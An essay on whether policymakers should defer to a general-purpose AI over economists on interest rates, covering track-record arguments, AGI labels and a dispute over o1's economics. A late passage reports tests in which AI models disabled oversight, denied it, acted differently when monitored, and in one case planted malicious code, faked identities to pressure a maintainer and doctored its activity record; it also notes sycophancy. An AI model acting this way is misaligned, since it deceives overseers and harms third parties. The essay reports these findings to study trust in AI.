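# Whether a General-Purpose AI Could Be Trusted over Human Experts on Economic Policy

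## What it means to defer to an authority on economic policy

Governments and central banks have long taken advice from economists on economic policy, which includes setting taxes, tariffs, spending and interest rates. Some people now think that an artificial intelligence (AI) system with general ability at or above the human level would be a better adviser, and that policymakers and the public should believe it over economists when the two disagree.

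A central bank might have to set its interest rate when inflation is 3%, above its 2% target, and unemployment is rising. A lower rate would make borrowing cheaper, which tends to raise spending and hiring but also prices. If an AI system advises the bank to cut the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, and most of the economists the bank consults advise holding it, should the bank believe the AI or the economists? Which should a citizen who reads about the dispute believe?

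The Federal Reserve (the "Fed"), the US central bank, faced much the same choice in December 2025. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2025), Jerome Powell, then its chair, put inflation at 2.8% and unemployment at 4.4% and edging up, and announced a quarter-point rate cut. Conditions have since changed, and International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026) reported a year later that economists widely expected the Fed to raise its rate.

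### The four parts of the advice

"Cut by a quarter point" sounds like a single claim. It rests on four, and an adviser may be good at some of them and poor at others:

- a reading of the present: inflation is 3%, the labour market is weakening, and the current interest rate is holding the economy back;
- a forecast: over the next year inflation will drift down and unemployment will go on rising unless the bank acts;
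- a claim about cause and effect: a quarter-point cut would leave unemployment lower than it would otherwise be and would add little to inflation;
- a weighting: the jobs gained are worth the extra inflation.

The reading, the forecast and the causal claim are factual. Each is right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants, but some are much easier to check than others.

Even assessing the current state of the economy takes judgment. When the Fed met in December 2025, a government shutdown had delayed the official jobs figures for October and November. Powell also thought that the published job growth of about 40,000 a month since April was some 60,000 too high, which would mean that employment was falling slightly. Some quantities have to be estimated because no statistical release reports them. In the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026), the Federal Open Market Committee,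 which sets the Fed's interest rate, describes the maximum sustainable level of employment as "not directly measurable". The same is true of the "neutral" interest rate, which neither restrains nor stimulates the economy. Duke University's *December 2025 Survey of Former Fed Officials & Staff* (2025) asked 32 people who had worked at the Fed, all in the same week, how policy compared with neutral. Eighteen judged it modestly restrictive, while fourteen thought it neutral or a little stimulative.

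A forecast has the advantage that anyone can later check it against the outcome. For example, the median Fed policymaker projected in December 2025 that inflation would be 2.4% in 2026. But an inflation forecast normally assumes some path for the interest rate, so it already depends on a view about the effects of interest rates.

The causal claim is harder to check because it compares two futures, and only one of them happens. If the bank cuts rates and unemployment levels off, the cut may have caused that, or unemployment may have been about to level off anyway. Checking is harder still because rate cuts take time to work. Powell remarked that the effects of the three cuts since September were only beginning to come through. Economists therefore estimate the effect of a rate change from many past episodes and from models, but they can't observe the effect of a particular cut.

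How to weigh inflation against unemployment is not a factual question in this sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI and the economists agree that a cut would leave unemployment 0.2 points lower in a year's time and inflation 0.1 points higher. Someone who thinks a point of inflation is as bad as a point of unemployment will favour the cut. If they thought inflation was three times as bad, they would favour holding, because the extra 0.1 points of inflation would count as 0.3 against a gain of 0.2. People can therefore disagree about the cut without either side being mistaken about the economy.

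Congress gave the Federal Reserve two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, without specifying how to weigh one against the other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Revised Monetary Policy Strategy Statement*. In its 2020 statement, the Federal Open Market Committee dropped a promise to take a "balanced approach" to the two goals. The version it reaffirmed in January 2026 again includes the phrase, for times when the goals conflict. It tells the Committee to consider how far each goal is from being met and how long each would take to reach, but gives no numerical weights.

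People who disagree about a rate cut may differ on any of these parts. Powell said everyone on the Committee in December 2025 agreed that inflation was too high and the labour market had softened. They differed in their forecasts and in how they weighed the risks. In the example, the recommendations alone (cut, hold) do not show where the AI and the economists disagree.

### Experts, authorities and deference

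Philosophers who study when to trust other people's word distinguish expertise from authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, follows the philosopher Alvin Goldman in treating expertise as an absolute standard, by which an expert knows more about a subject than most people in the community. Authority is relative to the listener, because an epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than you to judge a subject that its word gives you a special reason to believe it. A good second-year economics student might be an authority on interest rates for a reader who has never thought about them, without being an expert. Two professors of monetary economics are both experts, but neither need be an authority for the other.

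Whether the AI is an authority on interest rates therefore depends on who is deferring to it. It could be one for the citizen reading the news but far from one for the bank's chief economist.

Lange takes a fuller definition from another philosopher, Jäger, who ties authority to a particular subject, time and aim, such as forming true beliefs. An adviser who knows far more than you about banking regulation may know no more than you about inflation, and one who has not seen this month's figures may have lost last month's advantage.

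Deference means believing or acting on what a source says because the source says it. If an AI gives an argument for an interest rate cut, and a bank official works through it and finds it sound, the official has learned something from the AI but has not deferred to it. The official defers if they accept the cut because the AI recommended it. A person can also defer in action but not in belief, as when a committee member votes with a respected colleague while privately disagreeing.

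In everyday speech, "authority" can mean being better placed to know, being recognised as better placed, or having the power to decide. Under Jäger's definition, a source is your authority only if it is better placed to know and you correctly believe that it is. Distinguishing superiority from recognition is useful when the source is an AI, because either can occur without the other. People may not read the forecasts of a system with an excellent record, while millions may trust a fluent system with a poor one.

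On 10 December 2025, the twelve voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee had the power to set the interest rate, regardless of who understood the economy best. Nine voted for a quarter-point cut, one for a cut twice as large and two for no change (Federal Reserve, 2025). The AI in the example has no vote, and whether it should have one is a separate question from whether its advice deserves belief.

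### What a claim to AGI asserts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system claimed to match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. The systems that researchers have so far compared with economists are mostly language models, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce answers in words.

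To call a system AGI is to say that it can do many kinds of tasks at a human level. This leaves open how well it does any particular task, such as judging the effect of a quarter-point interest rate cut. The AI authorities Lange has in mind are mostly narrow, such as programs that read medical scans.

### Which economists?

"The economists" can mean one economist, the majority view of a panel, or an institution such as a central bank, and these are different standards to hold an AI to.

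In December 2025, the Fed cut its interest rate, although most of the former Fed officials and staff who gave a view on the rate in a Duke University survey disagreed. Of those 28 respondents, fifteen said that the Fed should hold, twelve that it should cut and one that it should raise. An AI that advised a cut that week would have agreed with the Fed but disagreed with the panel's majority. Compared with one panelist chosen at random, it would have agreed a little under half the time. If two of the fifteen had favored a cut instead, cutting would have been the panel's most common answer.

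An individual economist can be questioned and can explain which of the four parts of the advice the recommendation depends on. A panel averages out one person's quirks, but its members may not have talked to each other, and a majority may agree on a recommendation for incompatible reasons. A central bank has staff, internal debate and a legal mandate, and it must reach one decision. That decision reflects how its members weigh competing goals as well as what they believe about the economy.

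Readers of polls can also easily confuse what economists expect the Fed to do with what they think it should do. All but two respondents in the Duke survey expected the Fed to cut rates, including most of those who thought it should not. The economists who expected a rise in December 2026 were also predicting the Fed's decision, and their forecasts don't show what they would have advised.

### How the Clark Center panel works

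The most convenient record of what economists think about policy comes from the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago's business school, which regularly polls leading academic economists. Its polls formerly went by the name IGM Economic Experts Panel. The centre's page *US Economic Experts Panel* gives the number of economists it regularly polls as over 80. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* lists three panels and describes all the members as senior faculty at elite research universities in the United States and Europe, so they are a selected group rather than a cross-section of people who work on economic policy.

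*Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) describes how a poll works. The organisers write a statement on a current question, which a panellist or a member of the public may have suggested. They usually send a draft to the panellists, who can object to vague wording. Each panellist then chooses one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" with "uncertain" in the middle, rates their confidence from one to ten, and may add a comment. The centre publishes the answers under the panellists' names, with a tally that gives more weight to confident answers. Since September 2022, it has described the size of an effect only as "measurable", when the direction is clear, or "substantial", when the effect is large enough to matter for behaviour.

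A panellist can also choose "no opinion". When the panel was new, the blog Adam Smith, Esq. explained that "uncertain" is for someone who knows the subject and finds the evidence ambiguous, while "no opinion" is for someone who does not feel qualified to answer.

Gordon and Dahl looked at the panel's first 80 questions, up to October 2012, and found that only 6% of responses directly contradicted the consensus. This count is generous because it treats "uncertain" as no disagreement. For example, nobody agreed that the Fed's new policies of 2011 would add at least 1% to growth in 2012, while 54% disagreed and 41% were uncertain, and by this measure the panel had a consensus. When Gordon and Dahl counted every departure from the most common answer, the figure rose to 30%. The panel agreed most on subjects with a large academic literature and split almost evenly on newer ones, such as whether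 shale gas would raise US exports.

In later polls, leading economists were still divided or uncertain on many questions. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 responses that 179 economists on all three panels gave to 885 questions between November 2011 and January 2026. Of these responses, 21% were "uncertain" and another 18% expressed no opinion or abstained. Gürdal and Torul also put the questions to 15 language models. They caution that matching the panel's most common answer means matching the prevailing view, which is not necessarily correct.

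The panel's statements do not always keep the four parts of policy advice separate either. In one poll, the Clark Center asked whether the Fed "should be setting interest rates with the assumption" that US tariffs would have no measurable effect on inflation by the summer of 2026. The comments show that panellists were answering different questions, so the tally of votes combines answers to all of them. Eric Maskin of Harvard said he did not know the current inflation data well enough to judge. Erik Hurst of Chicago forecast when the effect on prices would end. Robert Shimer, also at Chicago, objected that a tariff's effect on inflation depends on what the central bank does. Ivan Werning of MIT addressed the trade-off itself and thought the best policy would let inflation run higher for a while.

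### Four positions

Someone who has to take a side over the quarter-point cut can approach the choice in four ways.

The simplest way to decide which to defer to is to find out whether the AI or the economists have been right more often on questions of this kind, and believe the one with the better record.

Others refuse to defer to a system just because it is labeled "AGI". They argue that a claim to general ability is not evidence that the system is reliable about interest rates.

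One can also weigh the AI's advice as evidence, perhaps heavily, alongside the economists' views and one's own reasons, without letting it replace them.

Finally, some people deny that any adviser, human or machine, can settle policy, because the choice between inflation and jobs is not a question of fact. They can still hold any of the other three views about an adviser's assessment of the current economy, forecasts and causal claims.

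## The case for deferring to the more accurate adviser

If an AI system has been right about the economy more often than economists have, then someone who sides with the AI whenever the two disagree should also be right more often. Philosophers call this the track-record argument. Lange credits it to Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, and Linda Zagzebski, who works on the theory of knowledge. If a source is reliably more accurate than you on some subject, adopting its answer gives you the best chance of a true belief. Splitting the difference or occasionally overruling the source pulls your accuracy back towards your own lower level.

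On this view, a more accurate adviser's verdict should replace your own reasons instead of adding to them, which philosophers call preemption. This goes further than the ordinary advice to listen to people who know more. Suppose a central bank official expects inflation to rise because shops in her region are still raising prices, but then learns that a more accurate adviser expects it to fall. If she follows the argument, she may go on thinking about the shops, but she stops counting their prices as a reason to doubt the adviser's forecast.

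The argument favours the more accurate adviser, whether human or AI. If economists have the better record on inflation, a citizen who accepts the argument should believe them over the AI.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about the economy, such as whether unemployment will be higher in six months. The AI gets 80 right and the official 65. Suppose their errors are independent, so the official does equally well on the questions the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. Their answers then divide as follows.

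| | Official right | Official wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| AI wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They disagree on 41 questions, and the AI is right on 28 of those, or 68%. If the official always sides with the AI, she scores 80. If she overrides it in a random quarter of their disagreements, she loses 7 correct answers and fixes 3.25 mistakes on average, which lowers her expected score to 76.25.

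The loss of 3.75 is a quarter of the 15-point gap between the two scores. It would be the same even if the official and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, because the questions only the AI gets right would still outnumber those only the official gets right by 15. Shared mistakes would make disagreements rarer and more one-sided. For example, the two might disagree on only 21 questions, with the AI right on 18.

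Overriding the AI improves the official's accuracy if she can pick out disagreements in which she is right more than half the time. For example, she may have Friday's jobs figures when the AI does not. If there are ten such cases and she is right in seven, overriding the AI in all ten raises her score from 80 to 84. If she is right in only four, her score drops to 78. She is right in 32% of disagreements overall, so picking cases only slightly better than at random would not be enough. To find out whether she can pick them well enough, she would have to record her overrides and score them.

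The arithmetic also applies only to yes-or-no questions. With numerical forecasts, mixing in a less accurate view does not always lower accuracy. The average can beat the better forecast because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If inflation turns out to be 2.4%, and the AI said 2.2% and the official 2.7%, their average of 2.45% is closer than either.

### AI Preemptionism

Lange adapts the argument to AI in a view he calls AI Preemptionism, which he later rejects. It holds that if a user rightly recognises an AI system as an authority on a subject at a given time, the system's output on that subject at that time should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. The system may lose this authority when its developer replaces it with a new version.

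Lange thinks the view is most appealing when a person has no prior opinion, or has conflicting reasons and no good way to weigh them. That description fits a citizen who has read one article in favour of a rate cut and another against it much better than it fits the bank's chief economist.

### Whether an authority needs beliefs

A common objection is that an AI cannot be an authority on anything. Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that an authority must know or understand much more about a subject than a novice does, and that knowing and understanding require beliefs. On this view, large language models (LLMs) cannot be authorities because they have no beliefs.

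The philosopher Rico Hauswald noticed that people stand in much the same relation to language models as novices do to human authorities. He saw three possible responses: deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority so that it doesn't require beliefs. He chose the third. On his account, deferring to a language model means taking its outputs as signs that certain claims are true, signs strong enough to justify believing those claims. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably related to the truth, whatever goes on inside the system.

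Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad, since it would count a tree's rings as an authority on its age because they reliably indicate it. Bell also doubts that a new definition helps with practical questions, such as which of two AI systems to trust on an unfamiliar subject. He suggests choosing between them as one would between human advisers, by considering whether they agree with other authorities, how they have performed in the past, and what biases they may have.

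Mizrahi's own objections are that language models are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard to whether it is true, and that they cannot take responsibility for what they produce or be held to account for it. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" The question is fair, since people rightly believe a thermometer's reading even though a thermometer has no regard for truth either.

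In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) also deny that an AI can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. But they allow that AI systems can hold a weak form of authority in some contexts, according to *New Publication*, a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine at a university in Zurich.

This dispute matters little for the rate decision, because the worked example used only the two scores and comes out the same whether the AI has beliefs or is an instrument like a thermometer. Mizrahi's point about responsibility matters more in practice. An economist who must answer for a bad forecast has a reason to be careful, and a system that answers to nobody lacks that safeguard. But if that makes the AI less accurate, the errors should show up in its record.

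### Formulas against clinicians

The idea that a machine might deserve more trust than a professional is much older than language models. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction, such as whether a patient will recover. In the clinical method, a professional considers the information and perhaps discusses it with colleagues, while in the mechanical method someone puts the same kind of information into a fixed formula.

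In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) counted 136 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of a formula on a wide range of outcomes. They concluded that the formula was "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the professional.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, analysed the studies statistically and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and professionals in 6% to 16%. In the remainder, about half, the two were similarly accurate. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces a lower figure for the share of studies in which professionals did better,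 no more than 5%.

This is good evidence that professional judgment can be less accurate than a very simple formula. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula has the advantage of being cheap and giving the same answer every time. The studies also suggest that people are good at gathering information but less good at combining it. Combining information is a large part of a rate-setting committee's work, because it has to turn dozens of statistics into one view of the economy.

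However, the meta-analysis covered human health and behaviour, and its mechanical methods were mostly equations and tables, so it doesn't show how well a language model would do on interest rates.

### Why national policy is different

A hospital may treat thousands of patients with the same condition and learn within months how most of them fared. Researchers can fit a formula to some of the patients, test it on the rest, and count its mistakes. If the formula starts to fail, mistakes accumulate quickly enough for someone to notice.

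In the worked example, the AI and the official would need to answer about 70 independent questions before a 15-point lead was twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for ruling out luck. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so at one question per meeting this would take almost nine years, and the AI's developer would have replaced it many times by then. Forecasts for other countries would supply more questions, but a shock such as a jump in oil prices hits many countries at once, so their outcomes are not independent.

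The bank's decisions also make forecasts harder to score. If an AI forecasts a rise in unemployment and the bank responds by cutting rates and prevents it, the forecast will look wrong. One could instead test the AI on past episodes such as the 2008 financial crisis, but if its training data covers those episodes, it already contains the outcomes the AI is being asked to forecast.

The economy also changes in ways that make old cases a poor guide. A formula for predicting relapse relies on next year's patients resembling last year's, but a pandemic or a new tariff regime may have few close precedents, and that is when a central bank most wants advice.

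None of this shows that economists are better. They face the same shortage of feedback, and a professional who rarely learns how a decision turned out has little chance to improve. Their records are also hard to assess, so a gap in accuracy between economists and an AI could exist for years before anyone could establish it.

### The advantages claimed for machines

People who favour deferring to AI may point to features that should make it more accurate. Lange lists several. A system trained on vast amounts of data can pick up patterns that no person could. It does not get tired and can be more consistent. It can improve faster than a human expert, who needs years to gain experience. It also has no career to protect, whereas an economist at the bank may hesitate to contradict the governor, and one who has argued for years that inflation is under control may be slow to admit that it is not.

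Some of these advantages are less secure for language models than for the narrow systems Lange mostly has in mind. He notes that a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question can depend on the order of the options. A person who asks whether the central bank should cut, hold or raise rates might get a different answer after reordering the choices. An AI has no career, but the company that built it has commercial interests. Bell points out that gaps in training data can act like a human expert's bias, and that language models tend towards sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear. A chatbot, like an ambitious aide, may tell a finance minister who plainly hopes for a rate cut that one is justified.

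A language model's advantage in breadth is harder to dispute. An economist may know the research on wages thoroughly and the research on bank lending hardly at all, while a language model can draw on both, though not necessarily well.

Consistency and breadth give some reason to expect good advice when an adviser has no track record. Once a record is available, they add little, because any benefit from them should already show up in the adviser's accuracy score.

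### Lange's three objections

Lange takes three standard objections to preemption and argues that each is more serious when the authority is a machine.

The first concerns uncritical deference. Authorities make mistakes and can overlook something that a non-expert knows. Listeners can often tell when a human adviser has done this, but when an AI is usually right and its reasoning is hidden, users may assume that it has already taken into account what they know. An official who has heard from several large employers that they plan layoffs might not mention this, assuming that the AI already knows.

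A preemptionist can answer that the worked example never assumed the AI was infallible. It was wrong on 20 questions out of 100, and deferring to it was still the best policy because the official could not tell which 20. Where she has information the AI lacks, she can give it to the AI and ask again, as Lange also suggests. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a restricted version of preemption along these lines, on which a person may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. I have no objection in principle to such exceptions, but they have a drawback.

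The more of them a preemptionist allows, the closer the position comes to Lange's preferred view, that we should weigh the AI's verdict as one strong reason among others.

The second objection is that preemption can trap people. Someone who is raised in a community that trusts a bad authority, and who sets aside their own reasons whenever it speaks, has no way to find out that it is bad. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it can shape what people read and because it shows few of the signs, such as hesitation or self-doubt, by which people recognise a failing expert. If the bank's staff, the financial press and the finance ministry all rely on the same model, an official who seeks a second opinion may only get that model's opinion again.

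Preemptionists reply that the rule covers only authorities that really are more accurate, so a person who defers to a bad one is misapplying it. That is true, but it is little help to someone who can't tell good authorities from bad ones. A better reply is that relying on one's own reasons is unlikely to correct the mistake, since they probably came from the same community as the bad authority. An outside check does help, and forecasts can be checked against the inflation and unemployment figures that statistical agencies publish regardless of what the AI predicted.

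*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* describes a related tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what it says because it is an authority.

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension that eases when the official separates evidence about inflation from evidence about the AI. She can set aside her own reasons about inflation and still examine the AI's past scores.

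Lange's third objection is that people who defer in this way give up their own grounds for belief and may get nothing in return. He gives the example of a doctor who stops using her own medical reasoning and accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case it relied on. A human colleague could at least have explained the diagnosis in terms they both understood.

The preemptionist can say that the doctor does have a reason to believe the diagnosis, since the system is usually right about such cases. She does not understand why the diagnosis is correct, but someone who mainly wants the right diagnosis may reasonably settle for accuracy without understanding. Preemption also allows her to study the case afterwards.

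Deferring works better for a patient than for a central bank. The bank has to explain its decision to the public and revise it when conditions change, and an official who knows only the AI's verdict cannot say what would change it. If she discards her own view, she also loses information about how confident to be. In the worked example, the AI is right 88% of the time when the official agrees with it and 68% of the time when she does not. If she ignores her own answer, she will be 80% confident in both cases. She will side with the AI either way, but a bank might well act more cautiously on a 68% chance than on an 88% one.

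Lange warns that specialists who always defer may eventually lose the skill they would need to catch the AI's mistakes. A preemptionist bank could guard against this by having its economists write down their own forecasts before they see the AI's, even if it then acts on the AI's. This would keep the economists in practice and let the bank check whether the AI was still more accurate.

### A record in the right domain

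The replies to all three objections assume that the AI is more accurate on the subject and that its users have good evidence that it is. Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify. He would require sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing reliability checks, and some way for users to notice when the system should not be trusted. Some medical imaging programs come close, as do some specialised systems in finance and engineering that people audit continuously.

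For the quarter-point cut, a suitable record would contain the AI's answers to questions like the ones the bank faces, given before the outcomes were known, alongside economists' answers to the same questions. The bank could build such a record for estimates of current economic conditions, by comparing them with later revisions of the data, and for forecasts of inflation and unemployment. Building one for the effect of the cut itself would be much harder, because the bank never sees what would have happened without it. An AI that had beaten the bank's economists at forecasting inflation for ten years would have earned deference on inflation, but the bank would still need separate evidence before deferring to it on the effects of a rate cut.

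## The case against deferring to a system because it is called AGI

A bank that has no record of an AI system's forecasts might fall back on the system's general ability. The argument would go like this:

1. This system is AGI.
2. AGI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.
3. Judging economic policy is an intellectual task, so the system is better at it than economists are.
4. When the system and the economists disagree about a rate cut, people should therefore believe the system.

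The label "AGI" is a poor reason to think a system is excellent on interest rates, even if it turns out to be. Critics of deferring to a system because of that label therefore don't have to show that it is worse than economists.

### Disagreement over the label

Because there is no agreed test for AGI, well-informed people can look at the same results and disagree about whether a system qualifies. This happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on its newest puzzle test for AI when run in the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% when run in software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist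 and long-standing critic of language models, disputed the label.

The two scores differ by 37 points, although the model is the same. A central bank would run the model inside another set of software, so even an agreed judgment about "Astra" might not apply to the system the bank used.

The creators of the first ARC test always said that beating it would not imply AGI, as Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in a remark reproduced in *o3 oh my*. A low score can still count against a claim to AGI. In April 2025 a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, cited o3's low score as evidence against calling it AGI, while accepting that a human-level score would not have shown general intelligence.

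The post was a reply to Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had declared that o3 was AGI in that blog's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He offered no definition and dismissed benchmarks, saying of AGI, "I know it when I see it." In a follow-up post, *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics, such as how President Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He admitted that o3 made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it, and he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it AGI.

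Cowen's Knoxville example shows how little an impressive answer can establish about policy. Answering the question required a forecast and a causal claim, and nobody could have checked either that day, so Cowen could judge that the answer was well informed but could not yet tell whether it was right. He did not conclude that governments should defer to o3, and he thought AGI would change society slowly.

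In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus complained that Cowen had ignored existing definitions of AGI, such as the classic one that it can do any cognitive task a human can, and had not explained why o3 qualified when earlier models did not. Marcus cited a test in which o3 got only about 87% of a set of additions right, where ordinary software would have got them all right. He also quoted the economist Brad DeLong, who had written of language models in general, "It's not reasoning, it's interpolation."

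Economists who disagree about the effects of AGI may partly be disagreeing about what the term means. Cunningham (2026), an economist who expects AGI to transform the world, lists Cowen among those who seem to expect much less from it, but is unsure how much of the difference comes from their definitions. If two economists can mean such different things by the term, a policymaker who is told that a system "is AGI" learns little without knowing which definition is meant.

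### From most tasks to one task

Suppose everyone agreed that a system matched or exceeded people on 90 of 100 intellectual tasks. The chance that economic policy was among the 90 would be less than 90%, because developers can train and test a system most easily on tasks where they can quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one. They can do that in arithmetic or programming, but seldom when judging the effect of a rate cut.

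Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called o3 and a rival Google model "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others, and that it often takes human expertise to tell which is which. If so, a bank would need its economists to judge whether such a system could replace them.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) calls inferring broad competence from strong performance on a narrow task a fallacy of composition. For example, people may assume that a model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans is good at diagnosis in general. They suggest that people make this mistake partly because the inference often works when applied to humans. Someone who can explain a difficult theorem can usually also add, but o3 showed that this need not hold for a language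 model.

Calling a system AGI also doesn't establish which people it matches. A system could do better than 90% of adults on questions about monetary policy and still do worse than every professional economist, because economists make up far less than 1% of adults.

A stricter definition, on which a system is AGI only if it outperforms specialists in every field, would avoid both problems. Any system that met this definition would be better than economists at economic policy. But confirming that a system met it would require first comparing it with economists in that field. The bank could then rely on that comparison, and the label would give it no further reason to defer.

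General ability is still some evidence of ability in economic policy. If the bank had to choose between two systems, neither of which had been tested on interest rates, it would be sensible to prefer the one that did well on hundreds of unrelated tasks. That is a reason to test that system on interest rates first, but it is far from enough reason to believe it over people who have studied the subject for decades.

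### Ability and candour

An adviser can also know the right answer and give a different one. Believing an adviser therefore requires some confidence that it is reporting its best judgment, which its ability alone doesn't provide.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole symposium, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) describes controlled tests in which some models tried to disable oversight, denied having done so, or behaved differently when they detected signs of monitoring. He also describes a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on tests in which AI systems took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, invented false identities to put pressure on its maintainer, and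 edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

None of these tests involved economic advice. The institute's researchers had switched off safeguards for their tests, and Brunnermeier stresses that the controlled tests show that such behavior can occur under conditions designed to bring it out, not how common it is in ordinary use. Even so, the Mythos 5 case shows that a highly capable system can also deceive in ways that look deliberate. If a model can tell a test from real use, its test answers may not predict its later advice, so a track record from ordinary use would give a bank better evidence.

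A system may also have learned the wrong aim without anyone noticing. Brunnermeier imagines a trading system that developers trained to earn good returns, using data from decades of falling interest rates. Holding long-term bonds paid off throughout those decades, so the system may have learned just to hold long-term bonds, in which case it will keep holding them when rates rise. Language models may become sycophantic in the same way if developers train them on users' approval and, in training, good advice is usually also the advice users welcome.

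### Cowen and Sumner on o1

In December 2024, four months before his claim about o3, Cowen made a narrower claim about an earlier OpenAI model, o1. He asked it for an essay on why macroeconomists find inflation so hard to predict and why this led them to reject monetarism, the theory that growth in the money supply has a stable relationship with inflation. He published the result in a Marginal Revolution post, *o1 explains why you should not dismiss Fischer Black on money*, where he called o1 "a very good economist" and invited readers to stump it.

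Scott Sumner, a specialist in monetary economics, accepted the invitation in a post on Econlib, an economics website. He couldn't find o1, so he used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. He asked it what happens to the quantities of oil consumed and produced if oil prices rise and the market remains in equilibrium.

The right answer depends on why the price rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that oil costs $80 a barrel, and buyers want 60 million barrels a day and sellers offer the same. For each dollar the price rises, buyers want one million fewer barrels a day and sellers offer one million more. The price could then rise to $90 because demand grew by 20 million barrels a day at every price, perhaps because of a cold winter, or because supply shrank by the same amount at every price, perhaps because of a war.

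| | Price | Buyers want | Sellers offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $80 | 60 | 60 |
| After demand grows | $90 | 70 | 70 |
| After supply shrinks | $90 | 50 | 50 |
| If nothing but the price changed | $90 | 50 | 70 |

The price is the same in the last three rows, but the quantity is different. Economists call it "reasoning from a price change" when someone predicts the effects of a higher price without asking what caused it. GPT-4o mini's answer matched the last row. It said consumption would fall and production would rise, which would leave 20 million barrels a day unsold, yet it described the market as in equilibrium. Sumner gave it repeated hints, but they didn't help.

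Central bank officials can commit the same fallacy of reasoning from a price change, because an interest rate is the price of borrowing. A rate may be low because the bank has made credit plentiful or because few firms want to borrow, so a low rate alone does not show that policy is stimulating the economy.

Readers of Sumner's post soon tried the question on o1 itself, which answered correctly. One found that o1 took 16 seconds, while o1-mini, a cheaper version, gave the wrong answer in a couple of seconds. Sumner added an update reporting o1's correct answer. Another reader, Vaidas Urba, told the larger model GPT-4o to avoid reasoning from a price change, and it gave three perfect answers and one good one in four tries.

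o1 had therefore answered Sumner's question correctly. But anyone judging "AI" by one of these models would have been wrong about another from the same company. Urba could prompt GPT-4o towards the right answer because he already knew the economics and which mistake to warn it about. A citizen who didn't would have had no reason to add the warning.

Sumner still rejected Cowen's verdict, because he thought o1's essay on inflation was poor. He had four main complaints.

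- The essay blamed technology, global supply chains, changes in union power and shifts in consumer behaviour for making inflation harder to predict. Sumner replied that none of them had done so. Commodity prices, for instance, affected US inflation more a century ago. He doubted that inflation had become harder to predict at all.
- It described measures of the money supply as once "dependable" guides to future inflation. Sumner said they never were, and guessed that the error came from textbooks.
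- It left out what he saw as the main reasons why the link between the money a central bank creates and the wider money supply had loosened. These were the interest that the Fed pays banks on the reserves they hold with it, and the difficulty of cutting interest rates below zero.
- It listed changes in the "velocity" of money as one cause, alongside others, of the weaker link between money and the economy. Velocity is total spending divided by the money supply. If people spend $20 trillion a year and the money supply is $10 trillion, velocity is 2. To say that the ratio of spending to money changed because velocity changed is to say that it changed because it changed.

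Sumner granted that o1 had far more information than he did and could write a better essay on the Fed's new policy tools, but he thought it lacked a kind of understanding that he struggled to define. He also mentioned "Gell-Mann amnesia", the habit of noticing a source's errors on one's own subject and then trusting it on other subjects.

Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *o1 is still doing well on monetary economics* (2024) that Sumner had graded o1's essay on the wrong question, because the essay was about why inflation is hard to predict today, not whether it had become harder to predict. This reply is weak because the essay opened with the claim that inflation had "increasingly confounded" economists, which is the claim Sumner was criticising.

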